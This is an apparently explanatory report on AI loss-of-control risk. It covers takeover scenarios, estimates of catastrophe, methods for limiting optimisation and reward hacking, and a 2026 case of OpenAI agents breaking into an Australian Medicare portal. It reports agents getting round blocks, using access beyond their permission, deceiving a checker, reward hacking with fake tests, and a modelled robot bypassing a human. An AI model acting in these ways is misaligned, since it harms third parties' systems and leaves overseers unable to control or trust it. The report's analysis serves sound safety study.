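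Most of these explanations agree that the fall depended on how the programs reacted to one another. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* describes simulations in which the fall was much smaller with fewer high-frequency traders or a smaller initial sale. Small crashes are common. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* cites a count of 18,520 crashes and spikes in US share prices from 2006 to 2011 that each lasted under a second and a half. Nearly all passed without wider damage, so we shouldn't assume that every fault in a coupled system will grow into a disaster.

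The flash crash supports only the claims about speed and about many systems acting alike, because none of the trading programs sought power or resisted the pause. But many separate firms had each automated a small part of the US stock market, and for a few minutes nobody controlled the combined system. No authority had ever decided to let a 9 percent rule run the market.

### A sudden loss of control

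In the best-known accounts of AI catastrophe, by writers such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one system quickly becomes far more capable than people. It hides its intentions until it is strong enough to win, then takes control before anyone can organise a response. This scenario depends on the system's abilities rising very quickly, perhaps because AI systems are doing the research that improves them.

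Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considers this picture of failure unlikely. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) instead describes a sudden breakdown involving many systems already in ordinary use. If training sometimes produces a system that seeks influence for its own sake, that system has a reason to score well in training, as with deceptive alignment. After deployment, it also has a reason to be useful and look harmless, since that is the easiest way to gain more influence. Over time, companies and governments would hand more and more work to such systems.

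Cooperation would remain the best strategy for these systems as long as people could replace them. The danger would begin once people could no longer recover from many of them failing together. Christiano expects this to happen first during a crisis such as a war or a natural disaster. In his scenario, a few systems stop doing their jobs, which makes the crisis worse. Others then face conditions unlike anything in their training and fail too, and frightened people add to the confusion. This would resemble the flash crash, except that afterwards people would face powerful systems they could not remove.

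Christiano also describes a version with no visible destruction, in which military leaders give an order and find that nothing obeys it. In the discussion of the post, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that wording like this leads readers to overlook the role of armed force. He thought AI systems in such a scenario would end up controlling automated armies. Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence.

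As this exchange shows, the sudden route depends heavily on how much work people have already automated. An AI system has to deceive or persuade a great many people if they still fly the aircraft, guard the data centres and run the power stations, but it needs far less help once those jobs are automated. Carlsmith lists other obstacles, including that some research needs laboratories and physical experiments, which take time however fast a system can think, and that the world's infrastructure mainly suits human beings. But he warns that a system could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling services that people want.

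There is little evidence for this route. The agents at Hugging Face coordinated without permission, but only to pass a test. Christiano himself did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and in the 2019 discussion his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe.

### A gradual loss of control

In Christiano's other story, no AI system has to secretly seek power. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short period, such as persuading a voter to support a candidate, but badly for helping the voter decide which candidate would create the kind of society he wants. As AI makes trial and error more powerful, institutions get much better at meeting the measurable goals. A police force could learn to reduce reported crime by discouraging reports, and a company could raise profits by manipulating its customers.

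A small version of this has already happened in US healthcare. *Rogue AIs*, part of a series on catastrophic AI risks, describes software that identified patients who might need extra care, using their recent medical costs as one measure of risk. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. It identified fewer than half the Black patients who should have received extra care. Researchers were able to expose this error in 2019 because they had independent information about how ill the patients were.

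Christiano worries that people may eventually be unable to make such checks. At first they notice bad proxies and improve them. Later, the institutions become so complicated that people need AI to find the faults, and that AI is itself optimising something measurable. People might also be getting richer throughout, so there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

By the time people decide that delegating their work to AI systems was a mistake, it may be too late to reverse it. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". In his scenario, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them from taking it back.

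*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument about the economy, culture and the state. All three currently serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, choose what to buy and go on strike. But Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on a less visible reason, which is that these institutions need people to function. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate.

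If AI takes over most of this work, institutions will have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens' taxes and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. An AI-run security force would weaken another check on governments, because human soldiers sometimes refuse orders to fire on their neighbours.

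Competition would keep the process going, since a company or country that insisted on human decisions might lose to one that let AI decide. Using one institution to repair another could make matters worse. For example, if a government taxed AI companies to pay every citizen an income, it would solve the immediate problem of lost wages, but citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed them.

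Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. They think this could plausibly lead to human extinction. In one model they use, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete, so wages may not give early warning of the harm.

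In this argument, unlike the rest of the case about wrong objectives, every AI system could be doing exactly what its owner asked. The strongest optimisers may be markets and competing states, which were pursuing profit and power long before AI. Aligning each system with its owner would therefore not be enough to prevent the harm.

### Would people really fail to correct course?

Dependence on a technology does not usually stop people from improving it. For instance, YouTube originally designed its recommendation program to maximise clicks, and later changed it to take account of viewers' feedback. A bad objective becomes permanent only if something prevents that kind of repair. AI systems that resist correction would prevent it, but then the gradual route requires the same power-seeking behaviour as the sudden one.

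Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments would themselves resist correction because they would be profiting from the arrangement. This often happens, and they point to the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence laws and public attitudes. But many governments did eventually restrict smoking, so the comparison shows that correction can be very slow, not that it becomes impossible. It would become impossible only if people lost the votes, money and knowledge they would otherwise have used to force a change.

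The oil comparison has limits too. Norway has very large oil revenues and remains a democracy, so strong institutions can apparently survive when a government depends less on its taxpayers. But people still fill every office in those institutions, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to change that.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unemployment or a serious accident could lead voters to demand restrictions, or cause an economic crisis that cuts off investment. A convincing account of gradual disempowerment has to explain why such interruptions would not happen or would not help.

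Shulman doubted that a half-controlled world would last. He argued that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to fix bad objectives, while people who could no longer fix them would go on to lose nearly everything else. Christiano also expected the gradual stage to be short, perhaps about a year in some cases. The two routes could therefore be stages of the same process, in which institutions slowly hand over authority and then quickly lose control of it.

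### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's estimate of roughly 5 percent concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, can make plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. It comes from these 2021 figures, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true:

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running total |
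|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that do not but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
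| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

By these figures, the chance of at least a trillion dollars of damage was 13.5 percent. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and damage on that scale would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense even if people regained control afterwards.

The fifth premise is that serious damage would grow into a worldwide loss of control. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that people would prevent this, because he expected smaller failures to lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. Accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and most people have chosen not to pursue human cloning. But he thought these corrections could fail if AI abilities improved too quickly, if safer systems were too expensive to compete, or if dangerous systems behaved well until it was too late to correct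 them.

Carlsmith announced his revised figure of more than 10 percent without publishing new numbers for the separate premises. Progress since 2021 makes the first two much easier to believe. Someone who considers both of them certain and keeps his other figures would get about 10 percent:

$$0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx0.10$$

Carlsmith's own low and high guesses for the premises gave overall estimates from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. The method also has known biases. People may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the overall estimate. They may also fail to imagine how different the world would be if the earlier premises were true. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5 percent, but he deliberately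 kept the two versions consistent.

He acknowledged another reason for caution, that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

### What other people estimate

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The average was 14.4 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. The median was 10 percent for a slightly different version of the question that mentioned people's inability to control AI.

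In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions, was 0.38 percent. Participants exchanged arguments for months, but the two groups' estimates hardly moved closer together.

These figures are answers to different questions and predate the incidents of 2026, so averaging them would be a mistake. Nobody has a track record of predicting events of this kind. An AI researcher may know a great deal about training models but little about whether governments would respond in time, and a good election forecaster may have no special insight into an unprecedented technology. The estimates are useful mainly as evidence that informed people disagree by a factor of ten or more.

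### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most detailed case that AI will not gain this kind of authority quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting organisations to adopt those products. Adoption can take decades. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and ways of working. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes could kill people, because hospitals and other users want evidence that a system is safe, and regulators require it.

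Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A system may be extremely good at planning and still have little effect if nobody lets it act. They reject the paperclip story because a system would have to perform reliably in less important jobs before anyone gave it control over important resources, and one that took instructions so absurdly literally would fail in those jobs. They recommend limited permissions, monitoring and automatic shut-offs, which are similar to the pause that ended the flash crash.

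This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a clever system will automatically control the world. It is less convincing where systems take access that nobody gave them, as they did at Hugging Face, or where goal misgeneralisation appears only after a system has moved on from those small jobs. Authority can also build up through many small permissions. In 2010, every trading firm could reasonably have considered its own software reliable and still have known little about how all the programs would behave together.

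Slow adoption doesn't by itself rule out gradual disempowerment, which would happen through slow adoption. The disagreement is over whether people would keep control as AI use spread. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much human work to shift towards supervising AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think competition would gradually remove the human supervisors.

### How hard would extinction be?

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the research organisation RAND considered whether an AI system could cause the most extreme outcome, human extinction, through nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule it out, but found that it would be immensely difficult in every case because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. Even killing 99.99 percent of eight billion people would leave 800,000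 alive.

Researchers concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI system would have to aim at it, gain control of important physical systems, and persuade or deceive people into helping without discovering its purpose. It would also have to keep itself running after the people who maintained its power supply and hardware were gone. An accident that met only one of these conditions would not be enough, and people would probably have time to notice and respond.

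The requirement that a system aim at extinction fits this report's subject less well than the others. A system with the wrong objective might cause enormous harm as a side effect, without trying to find every survivor. RAND's findings are therefore strong evidence against casual claims that a misdirected AI would kill everyone, but they have much less bearing on a disaster that killed millions, or on a world in which people survived but no longer had any say in how it was run.

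The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives no single probability for loss of control. It reports that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention, given how severe the harm would be. The group judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It published the report in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face.

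## Can a system be useful without optimising to the limit?

The harm from a wrong objective depends on how strongly a system optimises it, so developers can try to weaken the optimisation. They can also correct the objective as its faults appear, build systems that treat the objective as uncertain, or judge a system's actions instead of their results.

### Goldilocks' law

Marklund and colleagues' theorem about safe objectives assumes an agent of unlimited ability. They also prove that limits on an agent's ability can make even a poor objective useful, a result they call Goldilocks' law.

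The agent starts from $P_0$, an even mix of the policies that do best without any specific information about the environment or people's wishes. On average these give the contemporary value, $V_0$, which on the power grid is what people get if the agent does nothing. The agent can move away from that mix to raise its proxy reward $\hat r$, but it pays a penalty for the distance:

$$\hat P_\lambda \in \arg\max_{P}\Big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\hat r]-d_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)\Big)$$

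Here $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. According to the law, however little information about people's wishes a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy within that limit gives an average true value above $V_0$ at some $\lambda$ above zero. This requires only that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

When $\lambda$ is very small, the gain is roughly $\lambda$ times the covariance between the proxy and the true value across the starting policies. A proxy that tends to rank better policies higher therefore helps at first, even if the highest-ranked policy is disastrous.

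Suppose half of an agent's ordinary plans are worth 0.5 to people and nearly half are worth 0.7. A very small number tamper with the tests and end in a disaster worth 0. The proxy gives these plans 0, 1 and 3 points respectively. The average true value then depends on the pressure and on how rare the tampering plans are:

| Pressure ($\lambda$) | Value if 1 plan in a million tampers | Value if 1 in a billion tampers |
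|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitable proxy and a suitable pressure exist, but don't show how to find them. Both depend on people's true wishes and on the real environment, which developers know only in part. A developer's proxy may not be suitable, and the improvement may be tiny. In the example, a pressure of 8 is close to ideal if one plan in a billion involves tampering, but disastrous if one in a million does. A developer who inspected 10,000 ordinary plans would probably find no tampering in either case. Maier and colleagues think nobody can locate the turning point in advance.

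### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposed a way to limit optimisation without knowing how the proxy fails. She called it quantilisation, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it. The agent starts with a base distribution $\gamma$, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random.

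This makes any action at most $1/q$ times as likely as it ordinarily is. If $c(a)\ge 0$ is the harm from action $a$ and $Q(a)$ is the probability that the agent picks it, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

If ordinary actions cause an average harm of 0.001 and $q$ is 0.01, the expected harm is at most 0.1. It reaches that level only if all the ordinary harm comes from the top-scoring 1 percent of actions. In the tampering example, the same $q$ gives an average value of almost 0.70 whether one plan in a million tampers or one in a billion, and the agent tampers at most once in 10,000 attempts.

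Best-of-$n$ sampling, which Gao and colleagues tested, has a similar limit. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the $n$ that the chatbot writes, so it becomes at most $n$ times as likely as it would be if the chatbot wrote only one.

The forum post *When to use quantilization* explains why Taylor's guarantee is the best available if unseen effects can only be harmful. A method that made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely would break the guarantee if all the hidden harm came from that action. Among methods that stay within the $1/q$ limit, quantilisation also gets the highest proxy score.

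The same limit applies to brilliant actions. Suppose a person would think of a certain cure once in a billion attempts. With $q$ at 0.01, the agent would find it at most once in ten million attempts. To find it once in a thousand attempts, the agent would need a $q$ of at most one in a million, which would raise the bound on expected harm from 0.1 to at least 1,000. If harm means the probability of a disaster, any bound above 1 is useless. Quantilisation is therefore best suited to tasks that people already do fairly well, where a modest improvement is valuable.

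Quantilisation also depends heavily on the base distribution. Many tasks in the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in had no proper solution, so an agent could score only by cheating. If 1 percent of ordinary attempts at such a task involve cheating, an agent that picks from the best 1 percent will cheat every time. MIRI reports that quantilisation also works badly when ordinary actions tend to have extremely good or bad results.

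Long tasks are another weakness. If an agent chooses from the best tenth of actions at each of ten steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as usual. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions by assuming the harm done at each step is independent of the harm done at the others. That assumption doesn't fit an agent that finds a password at one step and uses it at the next.

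An agent that only has to do well enough might build or hire a maximiser to do the job. MIRI argues that quantilisation avoids this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. This condition was easier to assume in 2015 than now, when people routinely hand work to AI agents.

The guarantee also fails if ordinary actions have unseen benefits as well as unseen harms. The benefits may keep ordinary actions acceptable on average, and selecting for a high proxy score could remove the benefits while keeping the harms. *When to use quantilization* concludes that only exact imitation is safe in that case, and that experiments are needed to show whether any important task meets the method's conditions.

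### Penalties for leaving the base model

Chatbot developers often use a softer limit. They train the model to raise its reward but subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from before reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

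Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so it behaves like the agent in the table, with $\lambda=1/\beta$. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out a consequence. If two outputs are equally common in the reference model, the proxy alone decides which becomes more likely, even if it prefers the worse one.

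Unlike quantilisation, the penalty sets no fixed limit on how much more likely a single output can become. An extreme score can make a very rare output common, so the tail of the error matters again. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's errors are light-tailed, developers can loosen the penalty and keep making real gains. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the base model.

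Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured what the penalty does in practice. They trained two small models on school mathematics problems. In some runs a fixed rule checked the answer and its format, and in others another language model judged it. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model got right:

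| Training | 0.5 billion parameters, rule | 1.5 billion, rule | 0.5 billion, AI judge | 1.5 billion, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The larger model became almost useless when trained with an AI judge and no penalty. Models trained this way learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and formatting tags. The penalty prevented this collapse, but with the rule it lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points.

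Ackermann and colleagues' own method, gradient regularisation, did better in every column. It steers training away from settings where a tiny change to the model would sharply alter its reward, because reward hacking often depends on narrow peaks in the reward. They warn that the method could make matters worse if a proxy has a broad peak in the wrong place.

A strong penalty can suppress cheating by stopping the model from learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training a model on programming tasks that it could pass by writing its own test function. Without a penalty, 49.8 percent of the model's answers were wrong solutions with a fake test. A stronger KL penalty reduced the cheating, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's.

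The reference model may also have flaws. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a setting where training without a strong penalty made cheating less common. A stronger penalty cancelled this improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent, because it pulled the model back towards its original mix of honest and dishonest solutions.

### Stopping early

Developers can also stop training before the proxy diverges from the goal. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show how much stopping early can matter in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that contained a loophole, then measured its true performance on versions without it.

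The proxy reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 training steps. True performance peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass through the training data, and reached zero after two. Training used a small KL penalty throughout. Stopping at the peak would have preserved the real improvement, but the proxy reward did not show when that was. The researchers could identify the peak only because they knew about the loophole and could test without it.

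Deng and colleagues also tried restricting the direction of training as well as its length. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions its parameters moved in. Later training could change the parameters only along those directions. True performance was still between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. The method needs some training data that the developer already trusts. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary.

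Stopping training early doesn't limit how hard the finished system searches when people use it. A cap on an agent's time, computing or number of attempts would do that. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the unauthorised message board if they could reason for longer, which suggests that such caps would help. But the caps would also stop agents from finishing legitimate tasks that take days.

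### Repairing the proxy as training proceeds

If developers can change the proxy, they can look for its faults and correct them. Faults that rarely show up in ordinary outputs are hard to find. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI judge that scores typical outputs correctly but overrates a few rare ones. Experts can check some outputs and correct the judge before training begins.

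Suppose 1,000 bad outputs together make up one in a thousand of what the model ordinarily writes, and each expert label corrects only the output it applies to. By the researchers' theorem, experts could label 1.8 million ordinary outputs and, with 95 percent probability, still leave enough errors for strong optimisation to exploit. The researchers instead sample from what the model would write after optimising against the faulty judge, giving extra weight to its rarer outputs. With the same probability, labelling about 20,000 of these samples would correct every error.

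Their method also reduced reward hacking in experiments on clinical notes and on flattery. But the theory behind it assumes that the judge is never too far from the truth, and they acknowledge that developers usually cannot verify this.

Retraining the reward model that judges a chatbot's answers may not stop the chatbot from exploiting it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers retrained a reward model on the tricks they had discovered, but its accuracy barely changed, from 78.48 to 78.61 percent, and the chatbot kept exploiting it. Adding separate penalties for new tricks during training worked better, although the researchers tested this on one task at a time. Such penalties can only be added after someone notices a fault, so they offer little protection against a first failure that nobody can undo.

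### Systems that stay unsure of their objective

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that designers shouldn't give a machine a fixed objective. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he proposes machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences but start out uncertain what those are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would treat an instruction or a score as evidence about what people want. If its designers count outages on a power grid, the machine should remain unsure whether they would accept a permanently disconnected district, because they have probably never considered it.

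*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) mentions a similar earlier method, inverse reward design, which infers the intended objective from the one designers wrote and the setting in which they wrote it. The paper's own method instead trains a system to do acceptably across a set of plausible objectives.

Russell and colleagues used the off-switch game to show why uncertainty could make a machine accept correction. A robot is considering a plan whose value to a person is $U$, but it doesn't know $U$. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and let the person switch it off. If the person knows $U$ and chooses correctly, the value of letting the person decide is

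$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

so the robot never does worse by deferring. Suppose it thinks the plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while deferring is worth 6, because the person will stop the bad plan.

The standard objection is that this incentive disappears as the robot learns. If it becomes 99.9 percent sure that the plan is good, deferring is worth only slightly more than acting, 9.99 against 9.98. But if the person also chooses wrongly 5 percent of the time, the value of deferring falls to 9.49. In this example, the robot prefers to bypass the person once it is more than 95 percent confident, because it then trusts its own judgement more than the person's.

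This does no harm if the robot is right about what the person wants, but it is dangerous if the robot is confident and wrong. The robot has to infer what people want from what they say and do, using a rule that will be imperfect. A robot that assumes people always choose what is best for them would conclude that a gambling addict wants to lose money, and watching the addict for longer would make it more certain. Once it had no doubt left, it would again be optimising a fixed and faulty objective.

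Designers could require the robot to always keep some doubt about what people want, perhaps by allowing for preferences it has not thought of. People's preferences also change, which gives the robot a reason to keep learning. But too much doubt would make it ask about everything, and the off-switch game does not determine how much is enough.

Recent incidents show that a system that learns from people also needs to interpret their answers honestly, even when doing so would stop its work. Claude Mythos 5 recognised real targets more reliably when it had no task to abandon, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes took an automatic reply as permission. Neither developer has said that it built its model to Russell's design, so the incidents don't refute that design.

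### The pressure to remove limits

Developers have a reason to remove a limit when it makes their models worse. Ackermann and colleagues report that some recent developers, such as the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have dropped the KL penalty on tasks with rule-based rewards because it slows training and may not improve the result. The Kimi team kept the penalty to make training more stable. Olmo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, is a nonprofit, so wanting a better model can be enough reason to remove a limit, even without a profit motive.

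Dropping the penalty is reasonable when a rule can check an answer exactly. It is riskier for programming agents, because automatic tests are often faulty.

Competition sometimes favours keeping limits. Nobody could sell a mathematics model that gets 1.9 percent of problems right, so a developer with an exploitable judge has a strong commercial reason to keep the penalty. Commercial pressure is most dangerous when a failure is rare, appears late or affects people who aren't customers, because the developer then benefits from removing the limit while others suffer much of the harm. Limits that also improve performance, as gradient regularisation did in those experiments, are easier to keep.

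### Rules about actions

Instead of scoring outcomes, developers could judge a system's actions directly, for example by training it to imitate what people do. Marklund and colleagues contrast such deontological objectives with consequentialist ones, and their theorem about safe objectives does not apply to systems trained this way.

On the power grid, a rule could forbid the agent from changing a safety threshold or editing the simulator without an engineer's approval. If the agent obeyed, it would do neither without approval, however much that would improve the outage count. Nobody would need to predict every harmful result to write the rule.

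But replacing outcome scores altogether would give up much of what people hope to gain from advanced AI. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but has to know which actions are good in order to score them. *When to use quantilization* similarly predicts that a system built to imitate human reasoning could be much faster than people but would not reason better.

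One compromise is to score outcomes but forbid certain actions. This requires less knowledge, because people can often recognise an unacceptable method without knowing the best one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had such a rule, but they tried to deceive the checker they expected to enforce it. If training penalises only the violations a checker detects, the checker's verdict becomes another proxy.

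Software that withholds access is harder to deceive than a checker that reads the agent's records afterwards. Whatever its objective, an agent without permission to edit the simulator would have to find a way round the restriction first. But permissions cover only the actions that someone thought to restrict. If the grid agent could not disconnect the old district, it might instead lower the outage count by recording the district's outages as planned maintenance.

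## Why does the harm not stay where the system is built?

A developer decides what limits to put on an AI agent, but the people those limits protect may live in another country. For example, a company in California might train a model and run it in a data centre in Norway. A user in Brazil could then give it a task, and the agent could work through a cloud service in Ireland and damage a hospital's records in Kenya.

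An agent looking for the best way to reach its goal has no reason to stop at a border unless its objective or a safeguard takes account of location, or distance makes a server harder to use. A rule against crossing borders would be a poor safeguard, because it would stop an agent in California from looking up Australian health statistics, which is harmless, but not from breaking into an American hospital's computers. The relevant test is whether the agent has permission, and an agent that ignores the limits of its permission at home has no more reason to respect them abroad.

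### A question about skin medicines

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's universal health insurance. Its task was only to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency, then turned to Medicare's statistics portal. The portal repeatedly blocked the agent, but it found ways around the blocks, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese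 explained in Republic World's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, Says Australian PM Albanese*.

OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had used the public reporting page to run instructions on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

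OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials, but Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that the agent viewed credentials. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" because the data were aggregated statistics. He also said the system had not been compromised in any way, which is hard to reconcile with an outsider running commands on its server.

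As in the Hugging Face attack, an agent had trouble completing its task and treated someone else's security as an obstacle. It attacked an Australian agency only because the question was about Australia.

### Three months before the prime minister's office knew

The emails and text messages show how long the news took to arrive:

| Date in Canberra | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
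| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Some reports date the breach to 18 June, because it was still that day in the United States.

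More than half of those 92 days seem to have passed before OpenAI discovered the incident. It did so in a review of billions of past agent runs, after the Hugging Face attack gave it a reason to look. It then took about four weeks to email Services Australia, and used an inbox for security tips from the public. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government, which at first rated the incident as low impact.

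The Australian parliament's committee on AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. The victim was in one country and most of the evidence was in a company's records in another, so Australia depended on OpenAI to search those records and report what it found.

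Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that it had recently told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

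He also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. This is sensible, but it means that people who had no say in OpenAI's tests must pay for part of the protection against them. Anthropic told the committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems.

### More than 100 organisations

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about the activity of its agents during training and testing. Zahn explains that OpenAI sends a notice when a model has bypassed security controls without authorisation or made a service less available, and that it prefers to notify when in doubt, so a notice does not mean that an agent saw private information or compromised a system. The number may rise because OpenAI is still reviewing about 50 petabytes of records. The Straits Times'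 *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the review goes back to November 2025.

OpenAI generally withholds these organisations' names, so nobody outside the company can map them all. Four were Australian government bodies: Services Australia, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian Department of Health and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Information Age counts at least five Australian government websites, and the later New South Wales case may explain the difference.

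In the United States, press reports named the Commerce and Education departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*. Fortune (2026) describes agents requesting one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. This put their queries about FBI crime data, and one user's access key, into a publicly readable log.

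OpenAI's agents also took over DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade and that the agents left roughly 17,000 posts there. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. It is not clear whether the wiki's owners are among the 100.

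FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that Albanese said agents had wrongly accessed classified information in dozens of other cases. OpenAI's criteria for sending a notice cover much more than wrongful access to classified information, so the number of notices does not support his claim.

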